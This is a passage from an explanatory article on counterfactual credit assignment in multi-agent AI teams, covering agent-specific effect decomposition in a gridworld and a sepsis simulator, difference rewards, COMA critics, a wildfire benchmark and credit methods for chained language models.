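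The recorded return was 50 points below 233.2, the team's expected return when it chose pink. Actor 1's penalties were 10 points worse than average and actor 2's were 40 points worse, which accounts for the whole shortfall.

The same choice would look quite different after another set of draws. Suppose the decision and the routes were identical, but actor 2 had drawn the same penalty on all four pink cells:

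| Actor 2's penalty on each pink cell | Total counterfactual effect of picking green |
|---|---|
| −5 | −37.95 |
| −15 | −9.2 |
| −25 | +19.55 |

If all four penalties had been mild, green would look like a serious error judging from the log, because good luck reduces actor 2's penalty less in the green corridor, where penalties vary less. If all four had been middling, the hindsight effect would happen to equal the average effect exactly. The mean hindsight effect over all 81 combinations of draws is −9.2, which follows from the relation that Buesing and colleagues proved.

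Whether pink was the right choice also depends on the team's aim. If both actors had the worst possible luck, the team would score 153.2 with pink and 164.0 with green. A team that cared only about limiting its worst result would have had reason to choose green, even without knowing the penalties in advance.

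## Through which agents and which events did the effect travel?

If actor 2 had picked up the green object, it would have taken a different route later in the episode and received different penalties from the coloured cells because it was carrying a different object. The total counterfactual effect combines both changes in one number. We can use that number to tell whether the choice mattered, but somebody who has to improve the team also needs to know how the effect came about. For example, if a treatment failed because of how a colleague reacted to it, the hospital should look at how its staff and its AI work together, whereas a failure caused by the patient's physiology is a reason to look at the treatment.

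### Why not follow every causal path?

Statisticians usually approach such questions through mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its causal paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly. The pill also reduces the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The meaning of each path is obvious in this example because there are only two.

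In a multi-agent Markov decision process, each state affects the next one directly and also through each agent's action. With two agents, that makes three routes from one state to the next, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes over ten steps. Many of these routes don't help anyone understand the result.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al.) shows that grouping the paths by agent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI recommends treatments, a clinician can override them, and we want the part of a recommendation's effect that passes through the clinician. One path-based measure changes the recommendation the clinician sees but holds the patient's condition fixed. If the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over only when the patient is critically ill, this measure is always zero, even though a different treatment could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's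 later decisions. Another measure lets the condition change, but it can give a positive effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

An alternative is to copy actions from one simulated run into another. We first simulate the episode with the new recommendation and note what the clinician does. We then restore the recorded recommendation, but have the clinician repeat the decisions we noted while the AI repeats its recorded actions. The resulting change in outcome is the clinician's agent-specific effect. This effect is zero if the clinician never overrides the AI, because the clinician then behaves identically in both runs. If the clinician reacts to the patient's condition, it measures the effect of those reactions. The same definition works for any group of agents.

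### Four runs with the same luck

In their later work on decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the idea to all the agents together. Let a be the recorded action and a′ the alternative. Besides the recorded return and Y(a′), the return when everything responds to a′, we need two mixed runs:

- Y(a, agents respond): the environment receives a, but all agents take the later actions that they would have taken after a′.
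- Y(a′, agents repeat): the environment receives a′, but all agents repeat their recorded later actions.

All the runs use luck inferred from the same episode. The environment still reacts to the agents' later actions in the mixed runs. The effects are

total agent-specific effect = E[ Y(a, agents respond) | episode ] − Y observed

state-specific effect = E[ Y(a′, agents repeat) | episode ] − Y observed

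reverse state-specific effect = E[ Y(a, agents respond) | episode ] − E[ Y(a′) | episode ]

The last one is a "reverse" effect because it starts from the run in which everything responds to a′ and switches the action back to a, leaving the agents' later behaviour alone. The decomposition theorem is that

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

To prove it, take the total counterfactual effect and both add and subtract the return of the first mixed run, writing E for the expectation given the episode:

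E[ Y(a′) ] − Y observed
= { E[ Y(a, agents respond) ] − Y observed } − { E[ Y(a, agents respond) ] − E[ Y(a′) ] }

The proof assumes nothing about the agents, the environment or the randomness. It would work with any other quantity added and subtracted in the same way, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether the mixed run has a meaningful interpretation.

This formula is modeled on Pearl's formula for direct and indirect effects. Pearl also gives such runs a practical meaning. A firm might want to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it had made a certain decision. The competitor would react to the supposed decision, but the decision would have no other consequences. The first mixed run is a bluff of this kind, in which the agents behave as if a′ had happened.

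### The split in the worked episode

The split is easiest to follow for actor 2's penalties alone, again without discounting. The total effect on them is +48.75 points, the difference found earlier between the recorded 100 points and an expected 51.25.

In the first mixed run, actor 2 carries the pink object through the green corridor and loses 30, 40 or 50 points on each cell because the colors don't match. Its luck is the same as before. The expected penalty is 40 points at step 11, where the log contains no information about the penalty. It then rises to 46, 47.5 and 49 points, because bad luck on the pink cells makes the worst green penalty more likely. The expected total is 182.5 points.

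In the other mixed run, actor 2 carries the green object through the pink corridor. Actor 2 drew the worst penalty on all four pink cells in the log, so it would draw the worst penalty on each again. That penalty is now 70 points instead of 25, for a total of 280.

| Actor 2 carries | Route as recorded (pink corridor) | Route after picking green (green corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| pink | −100 | −182.5 |
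| green | −280 | −51.25 |

The effects are differences between these cells:

total agent-specific effect = −182.5 − (−100) = −82.5

reverse state-specific effect = −182.5 − (−51.25) = −131.25

total effect = −82.5 − (−131.25) = **+48.75**

The agent part is negative because it measures the effect of actor 2 taking the green corridor while carrying a pink object. Actor 2 would have taken that route only because it was carrying a green object, and with a pink one the pink corridor would have been better. The negative number therefore doesn't mean that actor 2 would have moved badly. Subtracting the reverse effect restores the green object, which reduces the expected penalties by 131.25 points.

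Adding the agent-specific effect to the ordinary state-specific effect does not give the total effect. The state-specific effect is −280 − (−100) = −180, so the sum is −262.5, which has the wrong sign and size. Triantafyllou and colleagues find the same failure in their discounted figures. Pearl explains that the simple sum works in linear models because reversing a change there reverses the sign of its effect without changing its size. The gridworld is far from linear, since the benefit of each corridor depends on the object.

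(These figures leave out the deliveries. Under the rules of the gridworld, a pink object taken to the green delivery cell would earn nothing, which would lower the agent part by a further 180 points and the reverse state part by 150. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe changing only the penalties in the mixed runs.)

### The same total can be split another way

In the theorem, the agents' behaviour changes first and the environment's response second. We could equally well change the environment's response first. Its effect is then the −180 just calculated, and the agents' change of route accounts for the remaining −51.25 − (−280) = +228.75. The total is again +48.75.

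| Order of the changes | Agents' later moves | Environment's response to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first | −82.5 | +131.25 |
| Environment first | +228.75 | −180 |

The agents' moves hurt the team in one split and help it in the other. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both orders for splitting a total effect into direct and indirect effects, and neither order is more correct. The results differ because the object and the route interact. Either change alone would have made the result worse, and only the two together would have saved points.

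Triantafyllou and colleagues use the agents-first order. They average over different orders when they divide the agent part among individual agents, but not when they separate agents from environment. Averaging in both steps would give +73.13 for the agents and −24.38 for the environment. This would remove the dependence on order but hide the fact that the two changes only work together.

Some methods avoid the difficulty by assuming no interaction. *COSAC* (2026), a training method for agents that act one after another, divides an agent's credit into the value of its own action and the value of its influence on later agents. It can separate the two cleanly because it treats the team's reward as a sum of contributions, one per agent. Under that assumption, the order of the changes would not matter, but the assumption would be a poor one for an object that is valuable only in the right corridor.

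### Which agents carried the effect?

Triantafyllou and colleagues next divide the total agent-specific effect among the agents. For every group of agents, they calculate the effect when only that group responds to the new action and all other agents repeat their recorded actions. They then apply the Shapley formula to these effects to calculate each agent's share.

Measuring each agent's effect separately is not enough, because the separate effects need not add up to the total. Suppose a clinician overrode the AI in the record, but would have accepted the different recommendation the AI would have made after the new action. If only the clinician responds to the new action, the patient gets the AI's old recommendation. If only the AI responds, the clinician overrides it as before. The better treatment requires both to respond, so each agent might have zero effect on its own even if together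 they would have saved the patient. The Shapley value would assign each agent half of the total effect.

The scores keep three Shapley properties: they add up to the total, treat equal contributors equally and give nothing to an agent that adds nothing. They also satisfy contribution monotonicity, which means that an agent's score depends only on what it adds to each group. If the agent adds at least as much to every group in one model as in another, its score in the first model is at least as high. Young proved in 1985 that no other rule meets all four conditions. Contribution monotonicity replaces Shapley's condition about two games played together and is easier to justify for a team of agents.

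In the worked episode, every group that includes actor 2 has an effect of −82.5 on the penalties, and every group without it has an effect of zero. Actor 2 is therefore assigned the whole −82.5. Actor 1 gets zero because it would have behaved the same way whichever object actor 2 picked up. The planner would have told actor 2 to go to the green delivery cell, but it also gets zero because an instruction has no effect on the board unless an actor follows it.

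An agent can therefore influence the outcome and still score zero. When actor 2's moves are copied into the mixed run, they already include its response to the planner's new instruction. The Shapley rule assigns the effect to whichever agent carried out the change, and none of it to an agent that only persuaded another agent to act.

### Changing the planner's instruction instead

Changing the planner's instruction at step 2 has the same total counterfactual effect as changing actor 2's pickup, but Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the two effects decompose entirely differently.

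The planner cannot change the board directly. If the actors respond to the new instruction, the instruction the planner really gave makes no difference to the environment. Both the state-specific effect and its reverse are therefore zero, and the whole effect is attributed to actor 2's response. On the penalties alone, actor 2 receives +48.75 here, compared with −82.5 when the question was about its own choice.

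The change comes from what counts as a later action. When we ask about the planner's instruction, picking up the green object is part of actor 2's response, so the object and the matching route stay together, but the mixed run separates them when we ask about the pickup itself. An agent's score thus describes how the effect of one action reached the outcome, not how well the agent behaved in the episode generally. The planner's score of zero doesn't mean its instruction was unimportant, because the scores divide up the effect of that instruction.

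### Which events carried the effect?

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the reverse state-specific effect among the states of the episode by adapting a measure from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020). The measure was designed to find where uncertainty enters a system. If a late train delays a second train, which delays a third, the measure assigns to the second train only the delay it adds to what it inherited from the first.

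For an episode, let D be the return when only the agents respond minus the return when everything responds. The average of D is the reverse state-specific effect. The log doesn't fully determine the luck, so D also has a variance. Now suppose we learn the luck one step at a time, in the order in which things happened. Each step removes some of the variance, and its score is

score of step k = ( variance removed at step k / total variance of D ) × reverse state-specific effect

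States before the changed action remove no variance from D, because the log already records what happened there. The later states' scores add up to the whole effect as long as D has some variance. If D has none, the rule gives every state a score of zero and does not divide the effect. When the agents act at random, the randomness revealed at each step comes from their choices as well as the environment, so a state's score does not measure the environment's contribution alone.

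In the green corridor, D depends on how much more actor 2 would pay for carrying pink instead of green. With the same luck, the difference is 35 points if it draws the worst penalty, 30 if it draws the middle one and 25 if it draws the mildest. At step 12, the log leaves a probability of 0.6 for the worst penalty and 0.4 for the middle one, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 5² = 6. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

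| Step | Average difference | Variance removed | Share of variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −30 | 7.5 | 37% | −48.2 |
| 12 | −33 | 6 | 29% | −38.5 |
| 13 | −33.75 | 4.69 | 23% | −30.1 |
| 14 | −34.5 | 2.25 | 11% | −14.4 |
| Total | −131.25 | 20.44 | 100% | −131.25 |

This matches the published result, in which four states have positive scores that decline over time. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the decline to greater uncertainty about the earlier penalties and cite the reward table as support. From the reward table alone, we would expect the opposite, because the green penalties vary more towards the end of the corridor. Before the episode, the four variances would have been 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. The order is reversed because we can infer nothing from the log about the luck at step 11, and more about the green penalty at each of the following steps.

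### Does uncertainty measure a causal share?

The average differences in the table rise from 30 to 34.5 points, while the scores fall from 48.2 to 14.4. Step 14 accounts for the largest expected difference in penalties and gets the smallest score.

The problem is clearer if we suppose that actor 2 had instead drawn the middle penalty on every pink cell. Its luck at steps 12, 13 and 14 would then have been in the middle third of the range, which always gives the middle penalty on a green cell. Carrying the wrong object would have added exactly 30 points to the penalty at each of those steps and an average of 30 at step 11. The four steps would have contributed equally, but the rule would have assigned the entire effect of −120 to step 11 because only that step would have been uncertain.

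Biologists have argued about a similar step from variance to causation for decades. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, builds on Richard Lewontin's 1974 critique and criticises the use of analysis of variance to compare the importance of causes. In his invented example, the choice of fertiliser explains far more of the variation in plant height than the choice of breed. A farmer might still gain more from a new breed, if the available new breed adds 5 units to the average height and the available new fertiliser adds only 3. Northcott measures a cause's strength as the difference between the level of the outcome under that cause and its level under a stated alternative. Reducing the variation in a cause can lower its score in an analysis of variance even when its average impact stays the same.

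Janzing and colleagues argue that uncertainty is sometimes the better quantity to explain. If a train is very late on average, the timetable is at fault, whereas large variation in its delay points to a problem in running the train. They also argue that several notions of causal influence are legitimate because people ask different questions about causes. These arguments support using variance to locate the source of unpredictability, but they don't justify multiplying a share of variance by the size of an effect and treating the result as the number of points that passed through a state.

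Another difficulty is that every state's score is either zero or has the same sign as the total, even if the change would have helped in one state and done harm in another. This happens because learning more about the luck can't increase the average remaining variance, so the shares are never negative.

The scores are more useful as a guide to where better information would help. In the worked episode, an investigator who could learn one more thing about actor 2's luck should ask about step 11. Triantafyllou and colleagues interpret the scores similarly, describing a high score as a sign that knowing the state would make the estimate much more precise. The average differences would better explain where the points went in the gridworld, and they are available because the return is a sum of separate penalties. In a medical simulation where the outcome is survival, there may be no such sum,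 which makes a rule based on variance more attractive.

### Tests in a simulated hospital

The sepsis simulator is a harder test because the agents respond to each other repeatedly. Each patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician either accepts it or chooses another treatment. The team succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. To give the clinician reasons to disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate version of the simulator, in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse than in the original.

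The episode described at the beginning, in which vasopressors at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success, splits as follows:

| Part of the effect | Change in probability of success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Later decisions of the AI and the clinician | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| Patient's response to the treatment | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.82 | 100% |

The reverse state-specific effect is −0.446, so subtracting it adds 0.446 to the total. The Shapley rule attributes about 26.5% of the total effect of the clinician's choice to how the AI's later recommendations would have changed in response, and about 19% to the clinician's own later decisions. Nearly all the uncertainty about the patient's share of the effect comes from the state at step 13, three steps after the decision.

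In a broader test, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 episodes in which the treatment failed. They considered every alternative action and kept the 8,728 that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8, so the results may not hold for actions with smaller effects. When they calculated the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects separately, the sum differed from the total agent-specific effect by up to 95%. The Shapley scores add up to that total by construction.

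The researchers also varied the clinician's trust in the AI, which determines how often the simulated clinician accepts a recommendation. As trust rose, the agent part shifted from the clinician to the AI, which received all of it at full trust. The result at full trust follows from the definition, because a clinician who always accepts behaves identically in every run and adds nothing to any group. The gradual trend at lower levels is better evidence that the scores reflect how much each agent controls the treatment.

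In Triantafyllou and colleagues' earlier study, the path-based measure did worse on this test, assigning a positive effect to the clinician even when the clinician followed every recommendation. That study also showed how often an action matters mainly because of another agent's reaction. With trust at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions with a total effect above 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The simulator supplies probabilities but no causal model, so the researchers had to assume how luck carries over from one treatment to another, and none of these comparisons uses a known correct answer.

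The division among states was tested on a smaller set of 437 actions, each taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end, with a reverse state-specific effect of at least 0.1 in absolute value and a variance of at least 0.01. In most of these episodes, a few states received most of the score, however long the episode continued. Estimating the patient's part accurately would therefore usually require knowing what would have happened in only a few rounds.

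### What the calculations cost

The exact Shapley calculation needs an effect for every group of agents, so the number of effects doubles with each added agent, from four for two agents to more than a million for 20. For larger teams, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a sampling method that Jia and colleagues developed for valuing data. If the effects have a limited range, the number this method needs grows only in proportion to n(log n)² for n agents. Its estimates still add up to the total.

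Dividing the effect among states takes more computation as the episode gets longer. For each state, the program samples the randomness up to that point, then samples many continuations for each draw and simulates two runs for each continuation. Treating several consecutive steps as one reduces the computation proportionally but gives a less detailed answer. If only one state matters, the program can find it with a binary search, checking which half of the episode removes the variance and then dividing that half again. The number of variance estimates then grows with the logarithm of the episode's length.

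In every simulated run, the agents also have to choose what to do in each new state. In the gridworld, the language model planner took more than 90% of the run time, and the two actors took the rest. A smaller planner would make the analysis much faster, but the team would have to use it in the original episode too. If an investigator swapped it in afterward, the replays would show how a different team would have responded.

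## What does a shared reward hide?

The gridworld calculations so far have relied on a log that lists each actor's penalties separately, but teams in reinforcement learning often have only a single team score. That score does not show which agent gained or lost which points. It also depends on everything the teammates do, so each agent has to separate the effect of its own action from the effects of its teammates' luck and the actions they try while learning. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise, but we still can't determine from the average who incurred which penalty in a past episode.

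### The same episode with only team totals

Suppose the log still recorded where both actors went and what they carried, but only the team's total penalty at each step. Actor 1 was alone on the pink cells at steps 10 and 11, and actor 2 at steps 14 and 15, so we would know who lost those points. At steps 12 and 13, both actors were on pink cells, and each could have lost 5, 15 or 25 points.

Each actor independently draws a penalty of 5, 15 or 25 points, all equally likely. At step 12 the team lost 40 points, so either actor 1 lost 15 and actor 2 lost 25, or the other way round. At step 13 the team lost 30, so actors 1 and 2 lost either 5 and 25, 15 and 15, or 25 and 5. Within each step, the possible splits are equally likely.

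Each explanation implies different luck for actor 2, and therefore a different expected penalty in the green corridor. With the ranking rule used earlier, the possibilities are:

| Step | Actor 2's possible penalty | Expected penalty with green | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −25 | −13 | +12 |
| 12 | −15 | −10 | +5 |
| 13 | −25 | −13.75 | +11.25 |
| 13 | −15 | −10 | +5 |
| 13 | −5 | −6.25 | −1.25 |

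The average change is +8.5 at step 12 and +5 at step 13, where the full log gave +12 and +11.25. The changes at the other steps stay as they were, so the expected saving on actor 2's penalties is

−10 + 8.5 + 5 + 10.5 + 25 = 39

and the inferred effect of picking up green is

−30 + 0.8 + 39 = **+9.80**

This is about half the +19.55 we found with the full log, although the episode is the same. We again used the reward table and log of Triantafyllou and colleagues, who do not make this calculation themselves. The six combinations of explanations give effects between +0.05 and +19.55. The true combination gives the largest effect because actor 2 drew the worst penalty at both steps.

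If the log recorded only the moves and the final score of 183.2, we would know that the eight pink-cell penalties totaled 170. There are 112 ways to reach that total. Across them, any one cell's penalty was 25 with probability 11/16, 15 with probability 1/4 and 5 with probability 1/16, which gives an effect of +8.77. Adding the two actors' penalties together therefore causes most of the information loss, and adding up the steps causes little more.

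Collecting more episodes would not resolve this. In *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask when a program can recover individual rewards from team returns alone. They assume that each agent has its own hidden reward, and that the team's reward mixes these in a way that could in principle be undone. The program can then recover the individual rewards up to an invertible transformation, so it might recover the logarithm of each reward, for example. If the transformation is increasing, training on the recovered rewards leads to the same best policy, but the recovered values are no longer measured in points.

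Their result is also about the rule that generates rewards. We already have that full rule for the gridworld in the reward table, but step 12 still has two explanations.

### How much noise do teammates add?

Before the episode, green was worth 9.2 points less than pink. Suppose actor 2 had to learn this by trying each object in many separate episodes and comparing the team's average returns. Actor 1's four penalties alone have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Actor 2 would need about 40 episodes with each object to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 4.6 points, half the difference it is trying to detect. If it could subtract actor 1's penalties first, it would need about 15. Without that subtraction, and with nine teammates like actor 1, it would need about 240.

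Training makes the noise worse because agents deliberately try actions they do not expect to be best. If a teammate tries a bad action while actor 2 makes a good choice, the shared reward counts against both.

### The team's score without one agent

A remedy for both problems is the difference reward, which Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, traces to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 1999. Agent i receives the team's reward minus the reward that the team would have received without agent i's action:

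Dᵢ = R(**a**) − R(**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here **a**₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's, such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so an action raises Dᵢ exactly when it raises the team's reward. An agent that pursues its own difference reward therefore does not work against the team. Rewards and penalties that teammates receive regardless of agent i appear in both terms and cancel. In the gridworld, actor 1's 70 points of penalties would cancel out of actor 2's difference reward.

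If the default in the yard is to go round, then with the inspector on duty and both robots in the strip, the difference rewards are −17 for robot 1 and −15 for robot 2. These are the single-robot improvements from before with the sign reversed, and they still do not add up to the joint change.

When credit is measured by removing an agent, a redundant agent gets none. If two fire crews put water on the same burning cell, removing either crew changes nothing, so neither gets credit for saving it. This is reasonable in training, where a crew should not learn to duplicate another's work, but it explains the outcome poorly because the crews' credit adds up to zero even though the team saved the cell. A related problem arises in tasks that succeed only when several agents act together. Removing one agent often makes no difference, so the agents get no signal to learn from. Moghaddasi describes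 a 2016 method, D++, that instead adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the score changes.

Calculating the second term usually requires an extra simulator run for each agent, as Tumer and Adrian Agogino did for air traffic in 2007. Agents can avoid the extra runs if there is a formula for the team's score. In a 2014 method called CLEAN, each agent always takes the action it currently estimates to be best and uses the formula to calculate what other actions would have earned. This lets the agents explore without disturbing one another.

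### COMA's learned substitute

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the extra simulations with a prediction. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's return from the state and the joint action. The credit for agent i's action is

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(b | hᵢ) × Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, b))

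where Q is the critic's prediction, hᵢ is what agent i has observed, and the sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken. The default action has gone. In its place is the agent's own average behaviour, an idea that Wolpert and Tumer had proposed in 2001 under the name "aristocrat utility".

Even with a perfect critic, COMA's credit is a kind of average effect, whereas the difference reward in the yard measures the effect on a particular day. Suppose robot 1 cuts through on 90% of days and robot 2 always does. A perfect critic predicts 17 if robot 1 cuts through and 16 if it goes round, so the credit for cutting through is 17 − (0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 16) = +0.1. Robot 1 gets this credit even on a day when the inspector fines the team, because the critic's predictions average over luck. The difference reward for that day, with the inspector held in place, is −17.

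### A wildfire that can be replayed

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts returns or how well the trained agents perform. Neither test measures whether the critic assigns credit correctly, so Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator, FLARE, to check this.

Fire spreads at random across a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft have up to 100 steps to fight it. At each step, every agent sees part of the map and picks one of 20 actions, each combining a move with a way of fighting the fire. All agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the burning added in that step. An episode's burn score is the average burning time per cell, with each cell's time capped, so a lower score is better.

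The simulator can save a fire at any moment, including the state of the random number generator, and rerun it from there with a different action. To calculate a difference reward, it repeats a single step without the water or firebreak that one agent applied. The agents' moves, the teammates' treatments and the random draws that spread the fire all stay the same. These draws don't have to be inferred from the record, as they do in the gridworld, because the simulator has saved the generator's state.

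In a test on 32 saved moments, replacing common random numbers with independent draws for the two runs multiplied the variance of the credit by 934. It also made 47% of the credits negative, even though treating a cell can never increase the burning in this simulator.

Moghaddasi then used a multi-agent version of PPO to train teams with four different signals. Each signal had eight training runs with different random seeds, and each trained team faced the same 30 new fires. Each score below is the average of the middle four of the eight runs.

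| Training signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Its lead was 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7). The lead grew to 9.9 points (11.3% against 21.2%) when the ground crews had a stricter water limit and firebreaks could start in more places.

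The local reward also gives each agent individual feedback, but it rewards work near the fire whether or not that work prevents any burning. It performed worse than the difference reward in every pair. Individual feedback therefore explains only part of the gain, and the rest seems to come from measuring what each treatment achieved. That measurement covers only one step, so a crew receives no reward when it builds a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later.

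The critic's credit was no better than the shared reward. Half of the teams trained on the critic's credit had stopped learning because their action scores had all moved outside the range the program allowed. Moghaddasi removed that limit and retrained, but the new teams burned 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for teams trained on the shared reward with the same seeds. Training the critic on replayed outcomes of untried actions lowered the figure only to 26.9%.

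### How wrong was the critics' credit?

To check the critics' credit estimates directly, Moghaddasi took the critics from the four runs that had not stopped learning. For each critic, the program saved the simulation at eight moments. From each moment, it tried each agent's 20 possible actions and ran the simulation to the end of the fire, using the same 16 sets of random draws for every action. Teammates kept their actions for the first step and then reacted to what they saw. An action's measured credit is its average return minus the average across all 20 actions, weighted by the agent's own policy. This is COMA's formula with replayed returns in place of the critic's predictions.

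All four critics predicted returns well, with an R² (the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for) between 0.91 and 0.95. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, no action changed the outcome in any replay, but the critic still gave the actions credit.

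These ratios are probably too low, because noise in the replays makes the measured credits look larger than they are and the critics' error look smaller. At an earlier set of moments in the fires, the ratios were 11 to 23 with 16 replays per action and 20 to 42 with 64.

A critic could exaggerate every credit and still rank the actions correctly. Uniform exaggeration would not harm training, because PPO rescales credit within each batch. We do not know whether the critics ranked the actions well, because the replays were too noisy to check. Moghaddasi increased the number of replays to 256 per action for one critic, but even that did not reach the precision set in advance.

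Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. Untrained critics of the same design did the same, so training had not taught the critics to tell the agents apart. But fixing this may not be enough. In a small trial with three seeds, replayed outcomes and a separate output for each type of agent lowered the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the teams still did worse than with the shared reward. The trial is weak evidence because two of its three policies froze.

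### Why a good fit leaves credit undetermined

Credit is the difference between two returns, and it is much smaller than either. The critic with the highest R² fit the returns well, with a typical prediction error of 0.012 compared with a standard deviation of about 0.055 in the returns. But the typical measured credit was only 0.00014, so the error was about 80 times the size of the credit. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels some of this error, but much of it remains.

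There is also a gap in the training data. After each step, the critic learns what followed the action that the agent took and nothing about the other 19. Suppose we change the critic's prediction for an untried action b by an amount λ and leave the rest alone. The fit to the data stays exactly the same. The credit of the action that the agent took changes by

−πᵢ(b | hᵢ) × λ

and λ can be anything.

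In the yard example, a short log might show both robots cutting through every day. A critic could learn the correct value of 17 for that choice but, with no data on robot 1 going round, happen to predict 0 for that alternative instead of 16. If robot 1's policy is to go round 10% of the time, the credit for cutting through becomes 17 − 0.9 × 17 = 1.7 instead of 0.1. The credit is 17 times too large even though the critic's predictions match the log perfectly.

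The argument holds strictly only for a critic that can store a separate value for every case. A neural network applies what it learns from one case to similar ones, so its estimates for actions the agents didn't take may or may not be accurate. Enough data on every action would close this gap, but eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions at every moment. FLARE tests one critic design in one simulator, so errors in other systems may be larger or smaller. But any critic that learns only from the actions agents took will have the same gap in its data.

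### Treating teammates as luck

When Kim and colleagues tested their counterfactual world models, which edit a recorded outcome, on agents that share a reward, each agent treated its teammates' choices as luck. In this single-step task, each of K agents sees a private whole number from −10 to 10 and picks a number in the same range. The reward for every agent is minus the sum of all the squared errors:

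R = −Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the number that agent i sees and aᵢ the one it picks. The best choice is obviously to match the number, but an agent that sees only the shared reward has difficulty discovering this. If 60 agents pick at random, an agent's own squared error has a standard deviation of about 87, and the sum of the other 59 has one of about 670.

Suppose an agent saw 3 and picked 5, and all the agents' squared errors totaled 900. The agent contributed 4 of that, so picking 3 would have reduced the total to the others' share, 896. An editing model only has to learn this subtraction, whereas an ordinary model has to predict the others' share.

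Kim and colleagues ran the task with 8, 20 and 60 agents. As the team grew, the standard training methods got rapidly worse, and the editing models were easier to learn than the ordinary ones. Comparing exact counterfactuals from a simulator generally worked better than comparing independent simulations, but it took a lot of computation. Each update needed 1 + 3K evaluations of the reward for K agents. With 60 agents, that was 181 evaluations, compared with 61 for difference rewards and 1,201 for a version of COMA that evaluated every alternative.

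With 10 million evaluations each, the exact counterfactuals did better than COMA at every team size. They also did better than difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents, and roughly matched them with 60. The learned editing models needed only one real evaluation per update and gave the best results when only those evaluations were counted. However, they first had to be trained on data in which one agent's choice changed and all the others stayed the same. Collecting this data requires a simulator and, for 60 agents, took about 437,000 evaluations, a small addition to the 10 million.

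The task suits the method unusually well because the reward is a plain sum and a teammate's error never changes the effect of an agent's own choice.

### Teams of language models

Language models that work in sequence, each reading what the previous ones wrote, also tend to share one reward, such as whether the final answer is correct. Their situation is easier to restore than a wildfire, because the text so far is a complete record of it. Recent methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed:

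| Method | Held fixed | Drawn again |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit policy optimization | The problem and the other model | The other model's answer, without the removed agent's text |
| C3 | The text up to the agent's action | The later agents' output, with a new evaluation of the reward |
| COSAC | The earlier agents' actions | The later agents' actions, scored by a fitted formula |

The first method comes from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a second, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. A Thinker whose reasoning doesn't change the score gets zero, whereas the shared reward would have credited it for the Solver's work. The Solver's credit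 can't be calculated the same way, because without the Solver there would be no answer. The Solver therefore learns from a combination of the team's score and its own solo score.

The gains over a shared reward were small and uneven. With one training algorithm, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to the training problems, rose for all four models tested by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On a smaller competition set, AMC23, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a second algorithm, the strongest model scored 84.4% on MATH500, down from 87.0% with the shared reward. The counterfactual method also used extra computation for the solo answers, so some of its gains might disappear in a comparison with equal computation.

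*COSAC* deals with longer chains. An agent's credit is the change in the expected team reward when its action becomes known:

Aₖ = E[ R | a₁, …, aₖ ] − E[ R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ ]

Unlike difference rewards, these credits sum to the expected reward for the actions taken minus the expected reward before anyone acted, because the middle terms cancel. The credits depend on the order in which the agents act, much like a Shapley calculation that uses a single order of joining. They too are average effects, because the expectations average over fresh responses from the later agents.

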